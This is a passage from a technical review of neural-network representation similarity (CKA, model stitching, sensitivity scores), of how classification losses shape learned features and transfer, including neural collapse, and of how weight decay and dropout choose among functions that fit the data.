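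CKA can also indicate similarity where there is none. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that this can happen because CKA is sensitive to the ratio of units to inputs. For two layers of p unrelated random units each and n inputs, CKA is about p/(p + n), so 1,000 units and 100 inputs give 0.91. With that many random units, every input is about equally unlike every other in both layers, so the two similarity matrices are nearly the same.

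### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter cuts two trained networks at a hidden layer and feeds the first part of network A into the second part of network B through a small connecting layer, usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Training adjusts only the connecting layer. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, researchers usually conclude that the two representations are similar. Rescaling a unit's output doesn't affect the result, because the connecting layer can undo it.

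Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, object that successful stitching shows only that the two parts are compatible. They trained one network to classify images by background colour and another by the shape of a handwritten digit. On images where colour and digit always matched, they could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. Yet the two networks would disagree on any image whose colour and digit conflicted, which is the kind of hidden difference researchers hoped to find by examining internal representations.

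Smith and colleagues then stitched a network that had seen only plain colours into one trained on grey digits, and trained the connecting layer to turn each colour into a digit label. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Random noise also worked if it formed one cluster per class. When they fed such clusters into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, it labelled them with 100% accuracy, though it labels real photographs with only 76%. This is probably because the connecting layer only needs to move each cluster to a place that the receiving network already gives the right label. Unlike the first colour-and-shape experiment, these extreme cases depart from the original method, because the receiving network never learned the task on which the connecting layer was trained.

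Balogh and Jelasity found a more basic failure when they stitched networks to themselves: the method often rated another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer itself. It identified the right layer 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in the vision transformer. In ResNet-18, they could feed the output of the last of eight blocks back in after the first block with no loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the connecting layer producing activations unlike any the receiving part normally gets, which happen to lead to the right labels.

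One recommendation is to train the connecting layer to reproduce network B's own activations instead of the labels. This always identified the right layer within a network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect B's later layers. It proposes matching the activations in those later layers as well.

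A failed stitch is not easy to interpret either. Balogh and Jelasity think it is still suitable evidence of dissimilarity, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may have missed a connecting layer that would have worked.

### Function and representation can come apart

The two earlier networks that computed the larger of two numbers had different intermediate values but the same outputs for every input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks. Such a network has no activation function. It turns an input x into hidden activations W₁x and then into outputs W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Take any invertible matrix G, replace W₁ with GW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The new network computes

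(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁x = W₂W₁x

so its outputs are the same for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tested. Its hidden activations, however, are now GW₁x.

For example, suppose the inputs a and b are each 1 or −1 and the network should output a + b. One network can have hidden activations (3a, b) and output a third of the first plus the second. Another can have (a, 3b) and output the first plus a third of the second. Both output a + b, but the CKA between their hidden layers over the four possible inputs is only 0.22.

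Two networks can also have identical hidden representations but compute different functions. For example, both can have hidden activations (a, b), which gives a CKA of 1, while one outputs a + b and the other a − b. Their outputs differ on all four inputs.

Braun and colleagues derive formulas for all the weights that minimise the training error, and these leave the hidden layer almost entirely free. One of their networks places items in a hierarchy without error while its hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. They also take a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits and reshape its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any predicted label in the training set. The output probabilities can change even when the labels don't, but the researchers can also disrupt the similarity matrix without changing the outputs at all,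 for example by adding units with no outgoing weights.

### Which kind of robustness restores the link

Trained networks don't usually contain elephants, so something must restrict their representations. Braun and colleagues tested three possible explanations.

Performance on new data can't be the reason in these networks, because the error depends only on the outputs, which depend only on the product W₂W₁, and G cancels out of that product. Robustness to input noise can't be the reason either. Noise of variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and this term also depends only on W₂W₁.

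Robustness to noise in the weights does restrict the representation. The hidden activations multiply noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the extra loss is therefore proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X now holds one input per column. G does not cancel out of this sum. All the networks that minimise the sum have the same similarity matrix, which the training data fully determine. In the example, they represent only a + b, and the CKA between any two of them is 1.

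Minimising the size of the weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², also leads to a single similarity matrix, but this matrix generally differs from the one produced by weight noise unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In experiments on training procedures, changing the regularisation could therefore shift CKA in the same direction in every run without changing the function. Comparing the shift with the variation between seeds would not reveal that the function was unchanged, because the shift would be real and repeatable.

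These proofs concern the weights a network could have, and don't depend on how training finds them. For instance, training the digit network from small initial weights gave it a representation that reflected its task. CKA may therefore still predict functional differences among networks people actually train, and experiments can test whether it does.

### Evidence from trained networks

The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) tests whether pairs of models that are more similar internally also disagree less often in their predictions. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports this test for image classifiers on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet. A good measure of internal similarity would have a high positive correlation in this test. Linear CKA's 14 correlations, across two measures of output difference, ranged from −0.24 to 0.37, and eight were within 0.1 of zero. Models that differ only in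 random seed may all disagree at similar rates, which would make a correlation hard to find. But researchers need this kind of prediction to tell which of two retrained copies behaves differently from the rest.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, starting both networks in a pair from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then trained on the same sequence of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, with a difference of no more than 0.2 percentage points between them. The similarity of the paired networks' internal representations, measured by CKA, still averaged only 0.86 over two layers. Five further pairs had not converged after 50,000 steps of shared training.

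The matched pairs disagreed on 3.1% of predictions, so they had not learned one function with two representations. After 10,000 steps, the 20 pairs disagreed on 2.7%. If accuracy and disagreement were measured on the same test images, the networks' average accuracies would allow at most 2.9%, so their functions differed about as much as they could at that accuracy. Mutlu also found that after 50,000 steps, pairs using leaky ReLU, a slightly different activation function, had more similar representations than pairs using ordinary ReLU (average CKA of 0.885 versus 0.845) and disagreed on fewer predictions (1.4% versus 2.6%). This comparison involved only five pairs, so it is weak evidence that CKA and disagreement are linked. The experiment also had no control pairs that differed only in seed, so the effect of task order could be smaller than it seems.

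Distances between weights are even less reliable than distances between representations. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 two-layer transformers with different seeds to classify elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input for each curve was 128 numbers based on counts of its solutions in modular arithmetic. On average, two networks gave the same answer for 99.2% of test curves, and no pair agreed on less than 98.8%.

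Konda also measured accuracy along the straight line between the weights of pairs of networks. The lowest accuracy on each line averaged 44% and was at most 82% for any pair. Part of this drop would be expected even if the networks computed identical functions, because Konda did not first match up their corresponding units. Averaging the weights of two networks whose units are in different orders generally produces a network that performs badly.

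High accuracy alone accounts for most of the agreement. The networks are about 99.1% accurate, so they would agree on about 98.2% of the test curves even if their errors were unrelated. Correcting for this gives an error consistency of roughly 0.55, so the networks share many of their mistakes but far from all of them. About 60% of the test curves had an exact duplicate in the training set. Konda reports that one representative network was still 98.9% accurate on the rest, but does not give the agreement between networks on those curves. The test curves also came from the same range as the training curves, so the results don't show whether the networks would agree outside that range.

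Konda did not compare the networks' internal representations with CKA, but all 50 networks attended mainly to the inputs at prime positions, which determine the other inputs. On other arithmetic tasks, such as modular addition, networks can reach the same answers by different algorithms.

### Comparing sensitivity instead of activations

CKA compares two layers' responses to a fixed set of inputs, but not how those responses would change if the inputs changed slightly. For example, given an input x, one layer could output x and another (3x − x³)/2. Both layers output 1 when x is 1 and −1 when x is −1, so their CKA on those two inputs is 1. But a small change in the input changes the first output by the same amount and barely affects the second, whose slope is zero at both points.

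Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, propose a score, S-RAS, that compares these sensitivities. For each input, they compute the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of each unit with respect to each part of the input. A small input change v changes the activations by about Jv, which has squared size vᵀJᵀJv. They average JᵀJ over inputs for a chosen set of input changes, which gives one sensitivity matrix per layer. If both layers' matrices are diagonal, the distance d between them is the root-mean-square of the logarithms of the ratios between corresponding entries, apart from a small stabilising term. The score is e⁻ᵈ, so it is 1 when the sensitivities match.

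S-RAS matched corresponding layers in small convolutional networks about as accurately as CKA (93.8% compared with 94.4%). Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also used sensitivity matrices to find small image distortions that would affect two groups of networks differently. With the architecture fixed, these distortions distinguished networks with standard training from networks trained by three methods on deliberately misleading images, but did not distinguish two of those methods, PGD and MART, from each other. The results also held for images and networks not used to choose the distortions. This is useful evidence that the training objective changes which image features a network responds to.

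They do not report whether S-RAS predicts disagreement between models' answers better than CKA does. It may not always do so, because the matrix G changes sensitivities as well as activations. The two networks that output a + b have squared sensitivities of (9, 1) and (1, 9) to their two inputs. Their S-RAS is about 0.11, even lower than their CKA of 0.22, although they compute the same function. Measuring sensitivity at the output would avoid this, but it would compare the networks' functions rather than their representations.

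### Interpreting a difference in CKA

Suppose networks trained with two different loss functions have a CKA of 0.80 at some layer, while networks trained with the same loss but different seeds have a CKA of 0.95. If there are many more inputs than units, it is fair to conclude that changing the loss changed how that layer arranges those inputs. The difference doesn't show that the networks give different answers, or that one will fail where the other succeeds. It also may not hold for other inputs, since the ranking of model pairs by CKA can vary between datasets.

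Even if CKA were 0.95 in both cases, the loss could still have made a difference. The networks could differ in a feature that varies too little to affect the score, or their later layers could use the same features differently.

CKA is more useful for deciding what to test next. It can help locate the layers that a change in training affects, as Kornblith and colleagues did for loss functions. An experimenter can then look for features that differ in those layers and construct inputs on which those features conflict. To find out whether the functions differ, the experimenter must compare the networks' outputs on those inputs.

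Representations also matter in their own right when someone reuses a hidden layer for a new task, but a low CKA between two layers need not mean that one is less useful. Mutlu trained new classifiers on the hidden layers of the paired networks. With 500 examples per digit, the classifiers' average accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples, they differed by 0.58 points, so the difference between the representations mattered mainly when data were scarce.

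## How the loss function changes what is learned

An experimenter can change the loss function while keeping the architecture, the data and even the starting weights the same, so its effect is easier to isolate than most. The common classification losses are all low when the network confidently gives the right answer, but they differ in which correct outputs have the lowest loss.

### Four classification losses

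A classifier with K classes produces K outputs, z₁ to z_K, and its answer is the class with the highest output. Let c be the correct class. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, turns the outputs into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and takes the negative logarithm of the correct one:

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between the network's outputs, so adding 5 to every output doesn't change the loss. The loss keeps falling as the correct class's output moves further ahead of the others, so no finite gap minimises it.

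Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of putting all the probability on the correct class, it takes away a share α and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The loss then equals

L = −log p_c + (α/K) Σ (z_c − zₖ)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The added term grows in proportion to the gaps, while the saving on cross-entropy shrinks towards zero, so the total has a minimum. It lies where the network's probabilities match the smoothed targets. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others, and the best gap is ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. The table shows both losses when all 999 wrong outputs are equally far below the correct one.

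| Gap | Softmax cross-entropy | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.05 | 2.54 |
| 9.1 | 0.106 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 0.006 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 2.00 |

Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = log(1 + exp(−z_c)) + Σ log(1 + exp(zₖ))

where the sum again covers the wrong classes. Here the level of the outputs matters as well as the gaps. With three classes, the outputs (12, 3, 3) and (2, −7, −7) have the same softmax cross-entropy, about 0.0002. Their sigmoid losses are 6.1 and 0.13, because an output of 3 counts as a confident "yes" for a wrong class. As with softmax, the loss has no finite minimum.

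Squared error sets a target for every output:

L = (1/K) [κ(z_c − M)² + Σ zₖ²]

The target is a constant M for the correct class and zero for every wrong class, and κ gives the correct class extra weight. If M is 60, outputs of 50 and 70 for the correct class give the same loss.

In principle the four losses favour the same answers. Cross-entropy losses are strictly proper scoring rules (*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, 2025), so only the true probabilities minimise them on average. If 60% of people would label a blurry photograph "cat" and 40% "dog", the best outputs under any of the four losses put "cat" first. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, changing the loss would therefore change the outputs but not the predicted labels. Any effect on the predicted labels must come from limited data, a limited network or incomplete training.

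Softmax cross-entropy does not by itself stop the weights from growing when the network can fit every label. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) shows this in a toy problem, where the weights kept growing under cross-entropy but levelled off under harmonic loss, an alternative that computes probabilities from distances. In ordinary training, weight decay or early stopping ends the growth.

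### Nine objectives on ImageNet

The cleanest controlled comparison is *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, in which Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine objectives, eight times each from different initial weights. Four of the objectives were the losses above. The other five modify softmax cross-entropy at the output layer:

- Dropout randomly switches off some inputs to the final layer during training.
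- Extra final-layer weight decay adds λ‖W‖² to the loss, where W holds the final layer's weights.
- The logit penalty adds β‖z‖², which keeps the outputs small.
- Logit normalisation divides the outputs by their overall length and by a constant τ, called the temperature.
- Cosine softmax replaces each output with the cosine of the angle between the final layer's input and that class's weights, divided by τ, plus a constant for the class.

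All five restrict how far a network can lower the loss just by scaling up its outputs.

The researchers tuned the training settings, including the number of passes through the data (epochs), separately for each loss on held-out images. Softmax networks trained for 146 epochs and squared-error networks for 196, so the networks differed in training length as well as loss.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Stanford Cars, fixed features | Stanford Cars, fine-tuned |
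|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% |
| Extra final-layer weight decay | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
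| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

On ImageNet itself the objectives are within 0.9 points of one another, though every one except squared error is significantly better than plain softmax. The third column of the table measures how tightly the penultimate layer, the one that feeds the final layer, groups images of the same class. Take the cosine distance between two images' representations, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Average it over pairs of images from the same class to get d_within, and over pairs from the whole dataset to get d_total. The class-separation index is

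R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Class separation is 1 if the representations of all images in a class point in the same direction, and 0 if they are on average as far apart as those of any two images. In the softmax networks, the representations of two images of the same class are on average 65% as far apart as those of two images from the whole training set, compared with about 15% in the squared-error networks.

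Kornblith and colleagues followed one network per objective through training and found that the differences in class tightness appeared early and the order of the objectives changed little afterwards. This suggests that the longer training did not cause the tighter classes.

### Class separation and transfer

Tight classes are a disadvantage when a network is reused for another task. To measure this, Kornblith and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its penultimate layer's activations for each of eight new datasets. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car, the softmax features gave 60.3% accuracy and the squared-error features 15.3%. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

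A plausible reason is that a new task often depends on differences within the old classes. If a network represents all sports cars almost identically, it keeps little information for telling one model of car from another. Oxford-IIIT Pets is an exception. 25 of its 37 breeds are already ImageNet classes, and objectives with somewhat greater separation did slightly better on it than softmax. Greater separation also helped when the researchers relearned the final layer for ImageNet's own classes from 40,000 images. They describe these representations as overfitted to the training classes, but not to the training images.

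The nine objectives differ in many ways besides class separation, so the correlation alone is weak evidence about the cause. A more direct test used only cosine softmax and varied its temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.03 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.5% or 77.6%, but it increased class separation from 0.475 to 0.770 and reduced accuracy on Stanford Cars from 51.8% to 25.7%. So one setting within a loss function can matter more than the choice between two losses.

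Almost all of these differences disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on the new task. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 86.2% for softmax and between 85.1% and 86.4% for the other objectives. Cosine softmax had the lowest average, mostly because of its lower accuracy on SUN397, a dataset of scenes.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA, a similarity score for hidden layers, to compare two networks per objective. Most layers were very similar whatever the loss, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network, starting around the thirteenth block. Fine-tuning changes these late layers substantially, so it can overwrite much of the loss's effect, which may explain the fine-tuning results. CKA can miss some differences, but those results are consistent with what it found.

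The researchers also repeated the experiment with Inception v3, another convolutional network, which allows a small comparison between loss and architecture. With softmax, switching from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points, more than any change of loss on ResNet-50. Class separation barely changed (from 0.349 to 0.356 for softmax and from 0.845 to 0.838 for squared error), and squared-error features again did very badly on Stanford Cars, with 18.8% against 64.4% for softmax. The loss therefore affected the penultimate layer far more than the choice between these two architectures did, although the architecture had more effect on accuracy. Switching to a transformer might have changed the representation more.

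### How much the predictions change

Kornblith and colleagues measured how often each pair of networks agreed on the images both got wrong. The networks grouped by objective, except that those trained with dropout were mixed with those trained with extra final-layer weight decay. Networks trained with softmax (with or without the extra regularisation) or sigmoid cross-entropy were fairly similar to one another. Those trained with logit normalisation or cosine softmax were less similar to this group, and those trained with squared error were unlike all the others. The results were much the same for overall agreement and for agreement on which images were right or wrong.

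A new loss therefore changes the function these networks learn more than a new seed does, which contradicts the strict version of the architecture-first view. The grouping shows that this effect is repeatable, but not that it is large. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a disagreement rate near 14% has a sampling error of less than 0.2 percentage points, and even a small shift is easy to detect.

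Seed noise was considerable. Even the most similar pair of networks disagreed on 13.9% of images, similar to the 16.0% that D'Amour and colleagues found among copies of ResNet-50. To reduce this noise, Kornblith and colleagues took the most common answer among the eight networks trained with each objective. After voting, even the two least similar objectives, softmax and squared error, disagreed on only 11.5% of images, less than any two single networks did.

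The systematic effect of the loss on ImageNet answers is probably somewhat smaller than the effect of the seed, though this comparison isn't exact. Eight votes don't remove all the seed noise, so two groups of eight softmax networks would probably still show some of the 11.5% disagreement. Voting also makes the answers more accurate, which leaves less room for disagreement. But voting can hide an effect of the loss. If seven of eight softmax networks label an image "cat" and only five of eight squared-error networks do, both votes are "cat", even though the loss has changed how likely a single network is to give that label.

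A vote among networks trained with different objectives was only slightly more accurate than a vote among eight networks trained with the same objective. If different losses led to very different mistakes, the mixed vote should have cancelled more of them.

The losses had a clearer effect on confidence. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between how confident a network is and how often it is right, was 0.073 for softmax and 0.016 for label smoothing, as one might expect from a loss that limits the gaps between outputs. But when the researchers rescaled each network's outputs by the single constant that best fitted held-out data, the order reversed, with errors of 0.027 for softmax and 0.044 for label smoothing. Since rescaling doesn't change the networks' answers, a distance computed from raw probabilities would overstate how differently the two kinds of network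 classify images.

The accuracy gaps between losses were larger on images unlike the training data than on ordinary images, but much smaller than on Stanford Cars. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, accuracy ranged from 21.8% for softmax to 24.8% for cosine softmax.

### Neural collapse

There is a theoretical case that even these differences should fade with enough training. Researchers have found that when a large classifier keeps training well after it fits every training example, its last layer approaches a simple geometric pattern known as neural collapse. In the ideal pattern:

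- all training images of a class have the same representation;
- the class averages are equally long, measured from their common centre, and as far apart as possible, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four;
- each class's final-layer weights point in the same direction as its average;
- the network chooses the class whose average is nearest.

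Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, prove that many losses share this ideal end state. Their model leaves out the earlier layers and lets training adjust the last-layer representation of each image freely, because a large enough network can produce almost any representation. They also assume that the layer has more units than there are classes, every class has the same number of images, and weight decay penalises both the final weights and the representations. Under these assumptions, every global minimum is a collapsed solution for softmax cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. Earlier work by others covers squared error.

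The reasoning for cross-entropy is roughly as follows. For a given total gap between the correct output and the others, the loss is lowest when all the wrong outputs are equal. The classes have equal numbers of images and equal penalties, so nothing favours one over another, and the cheapest arrangement is symmetrical. The only thing left to determine is the gap g, which minimises

log(1 + (K − 1)exp(−g)) + a(K − 1)g

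where a depends on the strength of the weight decay. Weight decay thus gives cross-entropy a finite best gap as well. Label smoothing simply adds α/K to a. In this idealised setting, it leads to the same arrangement as cross-entropy with somewhat stronger weight decay, only with smaller gaps.

Zhou and colleagues also show that cross-entropy and label smoothing have no poor local minima in this model, so gradient descent should find the collapsed solution. For focal loss, they prove this only in a region around that solution.

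Zhou and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. They trained wide convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each of the four losses. In the widest network, after 800 epochs, all four losses had produced nearly collapsed representations, perfect training accuracy, and almost the same test accuracy. Narrower networks and shorter training left noticeable differences between the losses. They conclude that one loss outperforms another only when training has not reached the ideal solution.

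### Whether collapse makes the losses equivalent

The ImageNet results are consistent with the theorem, because those networks were far from collapse. Their training accuracy was only 91.6% to 93.6%. One measure of collapse compares the spread within classes with the spread between them and is zero when collapse is complete. Kornblith and colleagues report 21.2 for softmax, 9.0 for label smoothing and 2.7 for the logit penalty. In the softmax network they followed through training, class separation peaked at epoch 32 and then fell, so the network was moving away from collapse for most of training. They stopped each run where held-out accuracy was best, as practitioners often do, rather than continuing until the theorem's conditions held.

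How fast a network approaches collapse also depends on the loss. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) finds that label smoothing reaches it sooner and more completely than plain cross-entropy. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a simpler classifier without hidden layers and compares cross-entropy with squared error applied to the softmax probabilities (rather than to the raw outputs, as in the ImageNet study). The learning speed for squared error contains an extra factor of

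(K/(K − 1)) p(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. At the start, when every class has probability 1/K, this factor is exactly 1/K, so with 1,000 classes learning begins a thousand times more slowly at the same step size. Two losses can thus favour the same answers and still produce different models after any realistic amount of training.

Transformers may take especially long to collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer trained on handwritten digits, an easy dataset, needed at least 400 epochs to meet a relaxed criterion and had not met the stricter one after 800. Language models are even further from the theorem's assumptions. Each possible next token is a class, so there are usually more classes than units in the last layer, and some tokens are much more common than others.

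Even complete collapse would not make two networks compute the same function. The theorem describes only the representations of training images and treats them as free variables, so it can't be used to predict where a network will place an image it has never seen. It also applies equally to two networks trained with the same loss and different seeds. Both should collapse to the same pattern, but the theorem does not rule out disagreement on test images. Zhou and colleagues compared test accuracies but not individual answers, so their experiments don't rule it out either. Their conclusion covers only accuracy, and they leave transfer and robustness to future work.

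If class separation harms transfer, longer training might well make features trained with different losses perform more similarly on new tasks, but mainly by making the softmax features worse.

### Transformers and larger datasets

Few recent studies have repeated the ImageNet comparison on transformers or larger datasets, and none discussed here measures accuracy, representations and individual predictions together. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) similarly describes research on harmonic loss as limited in scope.

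The largest experiment is in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares a family of losses, including cross-entropy, that convert outputs into probabilities in different ways. The loss with α = 1.5 (unrelated to the α in label smoothing) can give unlikely classes a probability of exactly zero. Since the gradient is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, it vanishes once the correct class's score is far enough above the others, and training stops widening the gap. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this loss reached 77.6% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for cross-entropy and 72.2% for the worst of the five losses tested. The researchers did not retune the training settings for each loss, so the low scores may partly reflect settings that suited cross-entropy better.

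Roulet and colleagues also trained transformer language models with 1.2 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens of web text. The model trained with the α = 1.5 loss was again slightly better at predicting the next word than the one trained with cross-entropy. This shows that a language model can be trained successfully with a loss other than cross-entropy. But they compared the models' scores, not their predictions or representations, so the two models could have learned nearly the same function or quite different ones.

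The closest recent repeat of the transfer result is in Harun, Gallardo and Kanan's *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025). They trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes and measured how well its features transferred to eight other datasets. Cross-entropy features were 17.7 points more accurate than squared-error features. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss function less well than the earlier one, because only the cross-entropy network used label smoothing and both networks were trained with a term that discourages neural collapse.

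Harun and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer, though only with cross-entropy. Transfer error averaged 63.5% for its more collapsed layers and 52.6% for its less collapsed ones. The link between collapse and poor transfer may therefore extend to transformers, but comparing layers within one network doesn't show what changing the loss would do.

More variation within classes does not always improve performance. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied the amount in ResNet-50 by adjusting the balance between two parts of the loss. The object detection score was 53.3 at a moderate level of variation, and 53.2 and 50.7 at the two extremes.

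A change of architecture had a similar effect in the VGG17 experiments. Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, and standardised the weights. Error on the original 100 classes hardly changed (12.5% and 12.6%), but average transfer error fell from 52.0% to 41.9%. Changing the loss had a larger effect in the same network, but this seemingly minor change to the architecture had more than half that effect.

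## How regularisation selects among functions that fit the data

When several functions fit the training data equally well, the training loss doesn't distinguish between them, but a regulariser can. The most common regulariser, weight decay, penalises the size of the weights. Its effect on the learned function isn't obvious, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function, but it is known exactly for one simple kind of network.

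### From a penalty on weights to a penalty on bends

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, study networks with one input x, one hidden layer and no limit on the number of hidden units. The units use the ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore contributes

w · max(0, ux + b)

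to the output, where u is the weight into the unit, w is the weight out of it, and b is a constant called the bias. This contribution is flat on one side of some point and a straight slope on the other side, so it bends the function at that point. The slope changes there by w|u|.

Weight decay adds a penalty of ½(u² + w²) for the unit and, in this analysis, none for the bias. Many pairs of weights produce the same bend, since doubling u and b and halving w leaves the unit's output unchanged. The penalty is smallest when |u| = |w|, where it equals |wu|, the size of the bend. These minimum penalties add up over all the bends to the total change in slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx.

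Straight lines need a correction. The line f(x) = x has no bends, but the network still has to build it from units, for instance as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which costs 2. The full formula for the lowest possible cost of a function f is

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(+∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. For f(x) = x, the second term is 1 + 1 = 2.

Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Joining them with straight lines gives a slope of 1 and then −1, a total change in slope of 2. The slopes at the two ends sum to zero, so the penalty is 2. A network with two hidden units can achieve this penalty by computing 1 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x), in which all four weights have size 1.

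Another function rises with slope 2 to (0.75, 1.5), falls with slope −2 to (1, 1), and then falls with slope −1 to (2, 0). Its slope changes by 4 and then by 1, for a total of 5. The slopes at the two ends add up to 1, which is less than 5, so the penalty is 5. Both functions have zero training error, but weight decay favours the first, which outputs 0.75 at x = 0.75, where the other outputs 1.5.

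Weight decay doesn't always select a single function. With the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), one can join the middle two with a flat line or extend both outer lines until they meet in a peak at (1.5, 1.5). The slope changes by 2 in total either way, so both functions have the same penalty. Savarese and colleagues trained one network with 20 hidden units and another with 100 on the same ten points, and the two learned different functions with the same minimal penalty. In such cases, something else, such as the seed or the optimiser, must determine which function the network learns.

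The formula also depends on the architecture. Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, extend it to several inputs. The penalty on a function then involves its Radon transform, which gives the function's integral over every flat slice through the input space, rather than a simple integral of second derivatives. Savarese and colleagues find that if the network consists of many deep networks side by side, the same penalty on weights favours using only a few of those networks.

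A network of unlimited width can approximate any continuous function, so the architecture alone rules out almost nothing. Savarese and colleagues conclude that at this width the architecture only determines which functions the network can represent with small weights. If so, we can't separate the architecture's effect on the choice of function from that of weight decay, because the preference for some functions over others exists only when both are present.

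### Weight decay with normalisation layers

This analysis assumes that smaller weights produce gentler slopes. That assumption fails for weights followed by batch normalisation, which cancels their scale, so weight decay changes their effective learning rate instead.

A short calculation shows how. Let r be the length of a weight vector that feeds a normalised unit. The function doesn't depend on r, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector. Its length is G/r, where G depends only on the vector's direction. If the learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each update) is η, one SGD step turns the vector by an angle of about ηG/r² and adds η²G²/r² to r². Weight decay of strength λ takes away about 2ηλr². These two effects balance when r² = G√(η/2λ), and each step then turns the vector by about

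√(2ηλ)

Once training reaches this balance, the learning rate and the weight decay matter mainly through their product. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad ImageNet classes with many combinations of the two settings, and found that accuracy was sensitive to the product but relatively insensitive to the learning rate itself.

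The final layer usually has no normalisation after it, so the ordinary penalty still applies there. The penalty limits the size of the outputs and therefore the network's confidence.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability p at every training step and scales up the remaining units to compensate. (Dropout before the output layer was one of the nine objectives in the ImageNet comparison.) For a linear output Σ wᵢhᵢ, where the hᵢ are hidden activations, and squared error, the random switching adds on average

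(p/(1 − p)) Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

to the loss on each example. Like weight decay, this penalises squared weights, but it charges more for weights on strongly active units.

Weight decay and dropout can therefore select different functions. The earlier two-input model outputs w₁a + w₂b, where b is always twice a and the right answer is 10a. Of all the weights that fit perfectly, very weak weight decay selects (2, 4), which has the smallest sum of squares. If a and b are hidden activations with a very low dropout rate, the penalty is proportional to w₁² + 4w₂², which selects (5, 2.5). Both activations then contribute equally to every answer, so losing either one does as little damage as possible. For a new case with a = 1 and b = 0, the model trained with weight decay outputs 2 and the one trained with dropout outputs 5.

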